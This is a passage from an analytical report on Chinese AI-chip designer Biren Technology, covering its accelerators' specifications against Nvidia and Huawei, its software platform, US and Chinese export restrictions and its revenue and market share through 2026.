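The arrival of the BR166, Biren's most powerful product, fits the first explanation. Biren sold 12,150 BR106 chips and 320 BR110s from 2023 to June 2025, but no BR166s, which went into mass production in August 2025.

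The low base behind the 2,000% figure reflects cheaper products as well as few sales. In *壁仞科技 (06082)*, 黄, 曹 and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese brokerage Shenwan Hongyuan attributed the low gross margin in the first half of 2025 to the 106C, an entry-level card that carries a BR106. Biren's revenue from computing systems was about RMB26,000 per chip in that half-year, down from RMB35,000 in 2024.

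### How to compare accelerators

Chip designers state an accelerator's arithmetic rate in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second. The rate depends on the number format. Most developers train models in BF16. As SemiAnalysis' *BF16* explains, this 16-bit format takes up twice the space of the 8-bit format FP8. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to process. In its 2022 slides for Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, Biren Technology listed the BR100's peak rate as 1,024 TFLOPS in BF16 and exactly twice that for 8-bit whole numbers.

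The rates that Biren and Nvidia give for the 32-bit format FP32 describe different parts of their chips. HotHardware's *Chinese Chip Company Releases 77 Billion Transistor BR100 GPU* compared Biren's figure of 256 TFLOPS for the BR100 with 60 for Nvidia's H100. Biren's figure applies to the units that multiply matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of a neural network's work, while Nvidia's applies to its general-purpose vector units. For the BR100's vector units, Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34* (2022) calculated only 16 TFLOPS, about a quarter of the H100's rate. This weakness matters less for AI than for scientific computing.

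Memory capacity limits the size of the model that one accelerator can hold, and memory bandwidth limits how quickly it can read that model. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a chip has to read almost all of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A model with 25 billion weights in BF16 takes up 50 GB. At 1.64 TB/s, the BR100 could read it about 33 times a second, which limits a single user to about 33 tokens a second. The limit would be 80 for Nvidia's H20 and 96 for its H200. A server can use each read to produce tokens for many users at once, which makes the chip's arithmetic rate more important.

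The speed of the links between accelerators matters when a model is too big for one chip or when many chips train it together.

| Chip | Peak rate in BF16 or FP16 (TFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links to other accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR100 (announced 2022) | 1,024 | 64 GB | 1.64 TB/s | 512 GB/s |
| BR106 | Not published | Not published | Not published | 128–256 GB/s |
| BR110 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
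| BR166 | Not published; twice the BR106 | Not published; twice the BR106 | Not published | 512–576 GB/s |
| BR20X (planned for 2026) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 784 GB/s |

The BR100's memory bandwidth and link speed come from specifications Wccftech reproduced, and the Ascend's arithmetic rate comes from 黄 and colleagues. All the rates are theoretical peaks, which real programs rarely approach.

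On paper, the BR100 had almost seven times the H20's arithmetic rate but only 41% of its memory bandwidth, so it would suit training much better than generating text for a few users at a time. The H200 roughly matches the BR100's arithmetic rate and has nearly three times its memory bandwidth.

The BR110 is a small inference chip, partly for devices such as robots and industrial controllers. Few had been sold by mid-2025, so it can hardly have contributed much to Biren's growth.

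### How fast the BR166 might be

The BR166 closely resembles the BR100. Both join two dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) with an 896 GB/s link, and both can encode 64 video streams and decode 512. One version of the BR166 also has the same 550-watt power limit as the BR100. If the BR166 is largely a renamed BR100, its peak speed could be close to 1,000 TFLOPS. But Biren may have lowered that speed since 2022, for example to use dies with a few faulty parts or stay below a threshold in US export rules.

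黄 and colleagues arrived at a much lower figure. They noted that the BR106 handles about 1.5 to 3 times as many video streams as a 50-TFLOPS Huawei card, and inferred that it runs at 75 to 150 TFLOPS. That would put the BR166 at 150 to 300 TFLOPS. The method is weak because chips process video in separate circuits, whose capacity need not rise or fall with the arithmetic rate.

The same analysts also gave a figure of about 1,000 TFLOPS for the accelerator module in Biren's LightSphere X system, which uses the BR10X series, but did not specify the number format. Even if they meant 8-bit arithmetic, the BF16 rate would probably be about 500 TFLOPS, well above their estimate for two BR106 dies.

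*“港股GPU第一股”，国产算力新标杆* (付 and 董, 2026), a report from another brokerage, Everbright, described Biren's chips as broadly comparable with Nvidia's "H series" on total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's arithmetic rate by the number of bits in each value. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800, so a comparison with the whole series is not very informative. Both brokerages recommended Biren's shares.

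The BR166's BF16 rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 150 to 1,000 TFLOPS. At the bottom, the chip would roughly match the H20's arithmetic speed, probably with slower memory, and would appeal mainly to customers who could not get Nvidia's chips. Near the top, it would be a serious choice for training even if the H20 were freely available. Its resemblance to the BR100 makes the upper half more likely, but only a published specification or an outside test could establish the actual rate.

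### How two BR106 dies become one BR166

A foundry prints many copies of the BR106 die on a disc of silicon, tests them and cuts them apart. To make a BR166, a packaging company places two working dies and four memory modules side by side in one package. Biren calls this 2.5D packaging. The parts usually sit on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon whose fine wiring connects them. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that the BR100 used a version of this technique called CoWoS-S.

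The BR166 has twice the BR106's peak arithmetic and memory, but it will not always run twice as fast. The 896 GB/s bandwidth between its dies is the total for both directions, so each die can receive about 448 GB/s from the other. If the BR166 has the same memory as the BR100, each die can read its own half at about 820 GB/s. Data from the other half would arrive at little more than half that speed, so programmers have to keep data close to the die that uses it.

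Designers accept this drawback because very large dies are difficult to make. Chip-printing machines can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once, so Biren could not have printed the BR100's 1,074 square millimetres of silicon as a single die.

Smaller dies also waste less silicon. Suppose a factory leaves one random flaw per 1,000 square millimetres and any flaw ruins a die. The share of good dies is e^(−A/1,000), where A is the die's area in square millimetres. If a factory could print a single die of 1,074 square millimetres, 34% of such dies would work, compared with 58% of dies half that size. The factory can discard a bad half and keep the good one, so the same silicon yields about 70% more working chips. Real yields differ, partly because designers can switch off some faulty parts.

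Biren can also use one die design in several products. It sells the BR106 alone for smaller jobs and in pairs for larger ones, without paying to design another big die. When Biren announced the BR100, its technology chief, Hong Zhou, gave similar reasons to the Chinese electronics site ijiwei, citing more computing power, higher output, cheaper silicon and a more flexible range of products.

### Moving a model from CUDA to BIRENSUPA

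Biren's software platform, BIRENSUPA, has four layers. The lowest contains drivers, which let the operating system control the chip. The second contains a compiler, which turns programs into the chip's own instructions, and libraries of ready-made routines. The third connects to frameworks such as PyTorch, and the top layer contains finished applications.

A model that uses only standard PyTorch operations is the easiest to move from Nvidia's chips to Biren's. PyTorch runs matrix multiplications through a library written for the chip, so a developer can replace Nvidia's cuBLAS with Biren's suBLAS without changing most of the model's code. Biren also has substitutes for Nvidia's neural-network library and its library for passing data between chips.

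Routines that engineers wrote directly in CUDA take more work to adapt. On Biren's chips, as on Nvidia's, the programmer writes instructions for one thread and the chip runs them on many threads at once. 黄 and colleagues consider this design a better fit for CUDA-style software than those of some other AI chips. A program's structure can often stay the same, but engineers must rewrite any part that relies on Nvidia's special instructions or on-chip memory layout. Biren has also been adding support for Triton and TileLang, languages in which programmers can write such routines for several makes of chip.

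Developers then have to check that the model still gives the right answers. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, and small errors may build up over weeks of training. Next, engineers find the slow routines and adjust them to the new chip. This may take months, even if the program runs correctly on the first day.

In August 2026 Biren Technology announced that SUPACODE, its group of AI agents, was doing part of the work of adapting models to its chips by analysing new models, tuning routines and diagnosing faults. The company had adapted dozens of well-known models on the day they were released, and it said more than a thousand run without changes. It did not give speeds for these models or say how much engineering time a typical customer needs to move its own code. Coding agents could make customers considerably less dependent on CUDA, but Biren's Chinese rivals can use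 them too.

### LightSphere and the 30% claim

LightSphere X links chips with light because fast electrical signals fade within a few metres of copper cable. With copper, engineers must pack tightly linked chips into one or a few cabinets, where power and cooling limit their number. Optical fibre carries signals much further, so engineers can spread the chips across a room.

Biren launched LightSphere X in July 2025 with two partners, which 黄 and colleagues named as the optical chip developer Lightelligence (曦智科技) and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. Many optical networks send traffic through a central switch, but LightSphere X has a small optical switch at each accelerator, so operators can change which chips connect directly to each other. They can route around a broken card or rearrange the links to suit a different model.

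Biren Technology reported that the system had raised end-to-end training throughput by more than 30% on "typical MoE models". In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. These often sit on different accelerators, so the chips exchange data constantly. Such models probably benefit more than most from faster links.

Biren did not name the models, give the number of chips, or say what it had compared LightSphere with. The obvious baseline would be the same number of Biren chips with ordinary electrical links, but the company could also have used an earlier version of its software or another company's system.

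The claimed 30% rise in throughput would cut the time for the same work by 23% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3). If the comparison was with Biren's ordinary clusters, which use electrical links, and the whole gain came from less waiting for data, the chips in those clusters had been waiting at least 23% of the time.

That is hard to reconcile with Biren's claim of 95% linear scaling for a 1,024-card cluster in Nanjing, which it delivered to a telecom customer in 2024. This means the cluster ran at 95% of the speed expected from scaling up a smaller group of cards. Both claims could be true if the Nanjing test used a model that exchanges less data between cards, or if the smaller group was already slow. But a buyer could not use either number to predict the speed of its own model.

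#### The next generation

Biren showed its next SuperPods at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The range has versions that connect 16 and 128 accelerators over electrical links and one that connects up to 1,024 over optical links. The largest uses near-packaged optics, which place the parts that turn electrical signals into light beside the chip. According to Converge Digest (2026), the accelerators will use BLink 2.0, a new version of Biren's chip-to-chip link that lets one chip read another's memory directly and does some calculations inside the network.

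These systems depend on the BR20X, which will also support FP8 and FP4, a 4-bit format. Biren did not list either format among the main ones for the BR100. Native support would let customers fit two to four times as many weights into the same memory as with BF16. Biren has also promised more and faster memory but has not given figures.

In late August the company said it was still preparing the new chips for launch and production, so they cannot explain its revenue in the first half of 2026.

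### Outside tests and customers' experience

The best outside evidence on the speed of Biren's chips is from 2022, when the company took part in MLPerf, a set of speed tests used across the industry. In MLPerf's closed division, all entrants run the same models under the same rules. Biren reported first place among production chips in version 2.1 of the inference test for ResNet50, which classifies images, and BERT, an early language model. Its server partners entered some of the results independently. Nvidia's H100 was not yet on sale that August, as Huanqiu noted, so the category probably excluded it.

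It is not entirely clear which chip ran the tests. Biren later told investors that the BR106 had done well in MLPerf, but Demler's *Biren GPGPU Aims for the Clouds* says Biren was supplying early customers with the BR104 card in 2022. The BR104 was half of a BR100, just as the BR106 is half of a BR166, so the BR104 and BR106 may be the same die or closely related ones. If so, the result applies to a product now on sale.

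Even then, it would be of little use to a customer in 2026. ResNet50 and BERT are tiny compared with current language models and fit easily on one card, so running them tests neither memory capacity nor the links between chips. Biren's entries also did not cover training, which the company credits for its recent growth. No MLPerf result or academic measurement of the BR166 appears to be public.

Press coverage of the BR100 included little independent testing. ServeTheHome repeated Biren's claim that the chip was much faster than Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. HotHardware called the announcement a "paper launch" because Biren did not seem to have demonstrated the chip in public. Chips and Cheese analysed the design but did not test the hardware.

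Biren has released more about reliability. It reported that a thousand-card cluster had trained a model for over 30 days without interruption and had run for over five days without a fault. The software can apparently recover from a fault without ending the job, and Biren says restoring a model with 100 billion weights takes five minutes. If five days between faults were typical, a cluster of 10,000 cards would have one about every 12 hours, which would be tolerable if recovery took only minutes.

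The only public accounts of customers' opinions come from Biren. In August 2026 the company announced that several developers of large models had trained on its thousand-card clusters with the same accuracy as on "industry incumbent products" and at much higher speed. It did not name the developers or the products, and the choice of product matters because a BR166 could be much faster than an old A100 and still far slower than an H200.

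Repeat orders are more convincing than these statements. In November 2023 a large Chinese systems integrator, which assembles computing systems for others, signed a framework agreement with Biren worth about RMB368 million and placed a first order for RMB35 million. In April 2024, after receiving those products, it ordered another RMB168 million worth. The integrator evidently found the BR106 usable, although the orders Biren has described total only 55% of the agreement's value.

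## US and Chinese restrictions set against Biren's sales

For most of the first half of 2026, when Biren's sales rose sharply, China's government probably did more than the US government to keep Nvidia's H20 chip out of China. Earlier, US rules had left the H20 as the best AI accelerator Nvidia could offer in China and had disrupted Biren's production at TSMC.

US chip export controls help Biren by limiting what Nvidia and AMD can sell in China, but they also limit what foundries can make for Biren.

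### The October 2022 rules and TSMC

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced licence requirements for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. BIS said the requirements were meant to protect US national security.

A chip needed a licence if its total processing performance (arithmetic rate times bits per value) was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 GB/s in both directions combined. The requirement also covered chips that foreign foundries used American technology to make for Chinese customers.

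Biren's BR100 scored 16,384 on the arithmetic test, more than three times the limit, so whether it was restricted depended on its link speed. Bloomberg reported later that October that TSMC had stopped making Biren's advanced chips while it determined whether they needed a licence. In November the Financial Times reported that Biren had lowered the BR100's stated link speed from 640 GB/s to 576 GB/s. This 10% cut would have brought the chip under the link-speed limit without slowing its arithmetic. The new figure came from published specifications, which do not show whether TSMC accepted the change or made any of the slower chips.

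The BR166's fastest links also run at 576 GB/s, which may be a trace of the redesign.

### The Entity List

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route a year later, in October 2023, by dropping link speed as a criterion and keeping the limit on performance. To prevent new workarounds, it also limited performance density, which is a chip's performance score divided by its area. Under these rules, the BR100 would have needed a licence regardless of its link speed.

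BIS put Biren on the Entity List at the same time. BIS (2023) said it listed the companies because they were developing advanced computing chips, which can provide AI for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. It did not give any particular sale by Biren as a reason.

The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the notice covered 13 Chinese companies in two groups and gave them a "footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to goods made abroad. The 2022 rules had restricted particular chips, but the listing restricts Biren itself, so a foundry that uses American tools needs a licence to make any chip for Biren, even a slow one.

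Biren's revenue still rose more than fivefold in 2024, the first full year after the listing. But without the restrictions, Biren might have sold the BR100 in quantity years before the BR166 was ready.

### The chips Nvidia and AMD made for China

Nvidia also designed around the limits. In August 2022 US officials told it that its A100 and H100 chips needed licences, and gave AMD similar instructions about its MI250. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links, but the October 2023 rules restricted those too. Its next product for China was the H20, which scores 2,368, below the 2,400 at which licence requirements began for a chip of its density. AMD developed the MI308 for the same market.

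These weaker chips sold well. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China doubled from $12.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2024 to $25.0 billion the following year, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. These totals include gaming graphics cards and other products as well as AI accelerators. Biren's revenue jumped in the second half of 2024, when Chinese customers could still buy the H20 freely, so its early growth did not depend on Nvidia's absence.

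On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). AMD, told the same about its MI308, warned of charges of up to $800 million and expected to lose about $1.5 billion in revenue that year.

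Washington changed its position within months. In July both companies said that officials had assured them of licences, and in August the Trump administration announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that the government had not yet put the 15% requirement into a regulation. Nvidia's management said in the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), on 27 August, that some Chinese customers had received licences but that the company had shipped nothing under them.

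Nvidia estimated at the time that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues eased. It sold only about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift, whose summary of the November call attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and growing competition in China. US licences were available by then, so US rules alone cannot explain the shortfall.

### China's measures against Nvidia

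Chinese officials began to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip almost as soon as American officials relented on its export. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

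In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia had designed this less powerful chip to sell in China under the existing US limits. This is the clearest case of a Chinese restriction stopping sales that Washington allowed.

Reuters reported in November that the government had also barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. Builders of projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

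This rule could have helped Biren considerably, because several of its known customers have close ties to the state. But it came late in the year, and Biren needs time to sign contracts and deliver systems. The rule is therefore more likely to have affected Biren's unfilled orders in December than most of its 2025 revenue, though some customers may have known of the policy earlier.

Reporters learned of most of these instructions from unnamed sources, so their exact wording and force are uncertain. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* is firmer evidence of the result. It reports about $60 million in H20 revenue under the August 2025 licences for the fiscal year to January 2026.

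### The H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. This was a much bigger concession than the August licences for the H20, which is far slower. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for chips roughly in the H200's class, including some of AMD's, case by case instead of presuming denial.

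Nvidia received its first H200 licence in February, for small amounts and specific customers. The chips had to pass through the United States for inspection, which let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff. Nvidia later reported that it could not pass any of the tariff on to customers, so the tariff gave Biren little or no price advantage.

Chinese restrictions again limited Nvidia's H200 sales. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials were telling import agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Nvidia (2026) confirmed in its filing for the quarter to 26 July that sales "were restricted by the PRC government" and that it could not sell all the chips it had licences for. It took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments. In *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, Li (2026) described deliveries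 in mid-July as negligible even though more Chinese buyers had licences.

Beijing loosened its restrictions in August. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, received Nvidia H200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place for them but lacked the power to run them.

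At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). But in the quarter to 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products there from its Hopper family, which includes the H200 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Those sales were about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter, but 13 times Biren's revenue for the whole first half of the year.

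On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) linked the decision to Jensen Huang's departure as chief executive days earlier and to new US export rules. Nvidia's outlook for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

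Nvidia appears to have made this decision itself, under heavy political pressure, while it still had US approval to sell. Huang had returned as chief executive by early December, but Nvidia had not announced that it would resume sales.

### Whether Nvidia and AMD "exited"

Tom's Hardware reports that export controls ended American supplies, which is accurate for the H20 between April and July 2025. From August 2025 the US government was licensing some sales, but few took place, mainly because of Chinese restrictions.

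AMD had not exited China. It told investors in February 2026 that it had sold about $390 million of MI308s there in the last quarter of 2025, compared with Biren's revenue of roughly $140 million for the whole second half of that year. But AMD's business in China was small and unsteady, and it expected MI308 sales there to fall to about $100 million in the next quarter.

Nvidia came much closer to leaving the market for AI accelerators inside China, although it kept other business with Chinese customers. In the fiscal year to January 2026, its revenue from companies headquartered in China was $19.7 billion, only about $4.7 billion of it from the H20. The remaining $15 billion included products that do not compete with Biren's. It may also include accelerators for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, because Nvidia's filing classifies revenue by the customer's headquarters rather than by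 where the chips went.

The headline also appeared at an unlucky time, on 10 September, midway through the quarter in which Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China. Nvidia stopped those sales two months later.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Some Chinese buyers obtained Nvidia's restricted chips illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The estimate is uncertain, but even its low end is close to the 12,470 chips that Biren sold in the two and a half years to June 2025.

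The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened the rules on the H20. If that is right, the chips smuggled in those three months were worth several times Biren's sales in the following six months.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and that the Justice Department was also investigating. Huang's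 admission supports the view that smuggling was real but does not show its scale.

Nvidia's sales by country are a poor guide to smuggling. Revenue billed in Singapore rose 80% to $10.1 billion in the quarter to July 2025, but Nvidia said that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the restricted data-centre computing revenue billed there (Fortune, 2025).

Chinese companies can also use the internet to rent Nvidia chips located in other countries. In his opening statement, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott referred to reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

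A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) described it as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more computing power than about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

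The same rule could hurt Biren's supply by giving foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that chips from designers without US approval fall outside the strictest controls. The extra burden on Biren may be small because the Entity List already requires licences for much of this work. However, Biren could gain customers who have fewer opportunities to rent Nvidia's chips.

Smuggling and renting restricted chips reduce how much export controls help Biren, though probably more with some customers than others. A private AI developer may be willing to rent chips in Malaysia, but a Chinese telecom operator building a public computing centre at home can hardly do the same, and would run a serious risk installing smuggled equipment.

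### The dates beside Biren's revenue

A restriction was binding if lifting it alone would have let many more chips through. US rules have blocked sales of Nvidia's most powerful products to China since 2022. The situation changed more often for chips that Washington allowed at some point.

| Half-year | Nvidia's main chip for China | Binding restriction | Biren's revenue (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|---|
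| First half 2024 | H20 | None on the H20 | 39.3 |
| Second half 2024 | H20 | None on the H20 | 297.5 |
| First half 2025 | H20 until 9 April | US from 9 April | 58.9 |
| Second half 2025 | H20, about $60 million sold under licence | US until August, then mainly China | 975.7 |
| First half 2026 | H200, very few delivered | US until February, then China | 1,235.5 |
| Second half 2026 | H200 from August to November | Chinese limits, then Nvidia's own decision | Not yet reported |

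The timing is consistent with Biren gaining from Nvidia's absence. Biren's revenue rose sharply in the first full half-year after Nvidia's H20 chip became hard to obtain, and stayed high while the shortage continued.

A tiny share of Nvidia's lost business would have been enough to account for the increase in Biren's revenue between the first and second halves of 2025. Nvidia had about $7.1 billion of H20 business in the quarter to April 2025, including orders it could not ship. This may overstate normal demand, because some customers were probably stocking up. Biren's increase was about $130 million, less than 1% of two quarters of H20 business at that level.

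The timing is weak evidence because the same figures show so much unmet demand that almost any Chinese designer with a working product might have sold more. It is therefore hard to tell whether competition from Nvidia or the lack of a product as capable as the BR166 had held Biren back until then.

The BR166 went into mass production in August 2025, the same month that the US issued licences for the H20 and Chinese officials urged companies not to use that chip. Chips take many months to design and manufacture, so Biren must have committed to the BR166 well before the US began requiring H20 licences in April. The requirement may have brought the BR166 more customers, but it cannot be the reason Biren developed the chip.

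Biren's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 27% higher than in the previous half, a much smaller increase than the one before, even though Nvidia delivered very few accelerators to China. Sales therefore did not rise steadily the longer Nvidia was absent. Biren may have had too few parts to make more chips, or its customers may have needed time to install what they had bought.

Chinese restrictions were also partly connected to American ones. The Financial Times linked Beijing's campaign against the H20 to remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had said in July 2025 that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Years of US controls had also given China a reason to avoid depending on Nvidia. US policy may therefore have indirectly led to some of the help Biren received from its own government. But Beijing had promoted domestic chips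 long before 2022 and might eventually have restricted Nvidia anyway.

Biren's timeline cannot separate these causes because it does not show what the company would have sold if Nvidia had kept supplying the H20. There are also only a few half-years to compare, and the apparent match with the export rules could have disappeared if a few large clusters had been delivered on different dates.

Biren's revenue for the second half of 2026 will provide another comparison, since Nvidia sold billions of dollars of chips in China during part of that period. A fall in Biren's sales would suggest that its earlier growth depended on Nvidia's absence, but steady sales would be harder to interpret because customers may have ordered from Biren before the H200 arrived.

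## Biren's size beside the market and its Chinese rivals

Nvidia supplied about a third of the AI accelerators shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, and Biren probably supplied 1% or 2%. In the September coverage of Biren's results, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia was leaving China, while Blackwood gave Nvidia 97.6% of the country's GPGPU market. These claims contradict each other, and neither fits the first-half figures.

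### Where the 97.6% figure comes from

Blackwood did not cite a source for the undated figure or say whether it measures money or chips. It most likely describes revenue in 2024.

Before its listing, Biren gave investors estimates by the consultancy CIC of China's market for "intelligent computing chips", a broader category than GPGPUs. CIC put that market at $30.1 billion in 2024. The largest supplier, presumably Nvidia, had 76.2% of the revenue. The second largest, with 18.2%, was presumably Huawei, whose Ascend chips are not GPGPUs. No other major supplier had more than 1%.

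Leaving out Huawei's chips raises Nvidia's share:

76.2 ÷ (100 − 18.2) = 93.2%

That is the minimum, because it treats every remaining supplier as a GPGPU designer. Some, such as Cambricon, make other kinds of accelerator, and excluding those as well raises Nvidia's share closer to 100%. It reaches 97.6% if all the other GPGPU designers together had 1.9% of the wider market. The 97.6% figure is therefore believable for 2024, as is any other between 93% and 100%, but it was badly out of date by September 2026.

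### Nvidia's share in 2026

The newest estimates come from the market research firm IDC. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

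Nvidia's share was much higher in 2025. BTW Media, a technology news site, put it at 55% of about 4 million accelerator cards, with Chinese companies at 41% and AMD at 4%. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese companies had more than half of the market by July 2026. IDC's figures are consistent with that, since the five Chinese companies named above have a combined 47% and IDC tracks six more.

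IDC also separates GPUs from other accelerators. It counted 991,000 GPUs and 1.016 million other chips in the first half of 2026, according to *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a summary of IDC's data by the investment firm AdValorem. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the same number for the non-GPU chips, which outsold GPUs for the first time. Nvidia's 678,000 chips were about 68% of the GPUs, far below 97.6% even by this narrower definition. Its share of revenue was probably higher than 68%, because Nvidia's chips tend to cost more than Chinese ones.

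The figure of 678,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show only small licensed sales of the H20 and H200 to China before August 2026. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) pointed out that IDC had not said which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether they included the B200 and B300, newer chips that Nvidia cannot legally sell in China. IDC may have counted less powerful cards that need no licence, chips that server makers had imported earlier, or smuggled chips.

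Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that Nvidia's share in China was difficult to measure. He thought Huawei's Ascend chips had already overtaken Nvidia's in the data Huawei could collect, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). Xu has an interest in that conclusion, but the share is hard to measure. If IDC's total includes many smuggled chips, Nvidia's authorised business in China was much closer to leaving the market than a 34% share suggests.

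### Biren's share

Biren had 0.16% of China's market in 2024 and expected to take about 0.2% in 2025. CIC forecast the 2025 market at $50.4 billion, and Biren's actual revenue that year, about $145 million, was 0.3% of that forecast.

CIC forecasts that the market will reach $201.2 billion in 2029, and steady growth towards that figure would put it at about $71 billion in 2026. Biren's first-half revenue of $184 million would then be about 0.5% of half a year's sales. This estimate is rough because real markets do not grow so smoothly, but the 2026 market would have to be about half that size for Biren's share to reach 1%.

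If CIC's forecast was right, the market grew 67% in 2025. With a constant market share, Biren's revenue would also have grown 67%, or RMB227 million. It rose by RMB697.8 million, so about a third of the increase matches the growth of the market and the rest came from a larger share.

Biren's share of chips shipped is harder to estimate without shipment figures. In 2024 and early 2025, when it sold mostly BR106s, its revenue from computing systems was RMB26,000 to RMB35,000 per chip. The BR166 contains two BR106 dies, so RMB70,000 is a reasonable upper limit for the average revenue per chip across both models. At RMB26,000 to RMB70,000 per chip, the RMB1,168.1 million of computing revenue in the first half of 2026 represents about 17,000 to 45,000 chips.

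IDC's ranking is consistent with that range. Southern Metropolis Daily, which saw IDC's data, reported that Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads each shipped between 50,000 and 100,000 accelerators, behind T-Head's 133,000. The newspaper did not name Biren, so Biren probably shipped fewer than any of them.

| What is counted | Period | Nvidia | Biren (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPGPUs, by revenue | Probably 2024 | 97.6% | 0.2% |
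| All accelerators, by revenue | 2024 | 76.2% | 0.16% |
| All accelerators, by units | 2025 | 55% | 0.4–1% |
| All accelerators, by units | First half 2026 | 34% | 0.8–2.2% |
| GPUs only, by units | First half 2026 | 68% | 1.7–4.5% |

Biren's share in the first half of 2026 was therefore between 0.5% and 4.5%, depending on the definition. Tom's Hardware cited an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that Biren had less than 3% of the market in 2025. That is almost certainly true, but 3% of that year's cards would have been 120,000, several times as many as Biren could have sold.

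### The same market, very different growth rates

Moore Threads and Iluvatar CoreX, two other Chinese GPU designers, faced the same restrictions and customer needs as Biren. *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (Global Times, 2026) and *Iluvatar CoreX turns demand into profit* (Peddie) reported the two companies' results for the first half of 2026.

| RMB million | Revenue, first half 2025 | Revenue, first half 2026 | Increase | Growth | Net profit or loss, first half 2026 |
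|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren | 58.9 | 1,235.5 | 1,176.6 | 1,998% | −377.2 |
| Moore Threads | 702 | 1,736 | 1,034 | 147% | −11.6 |
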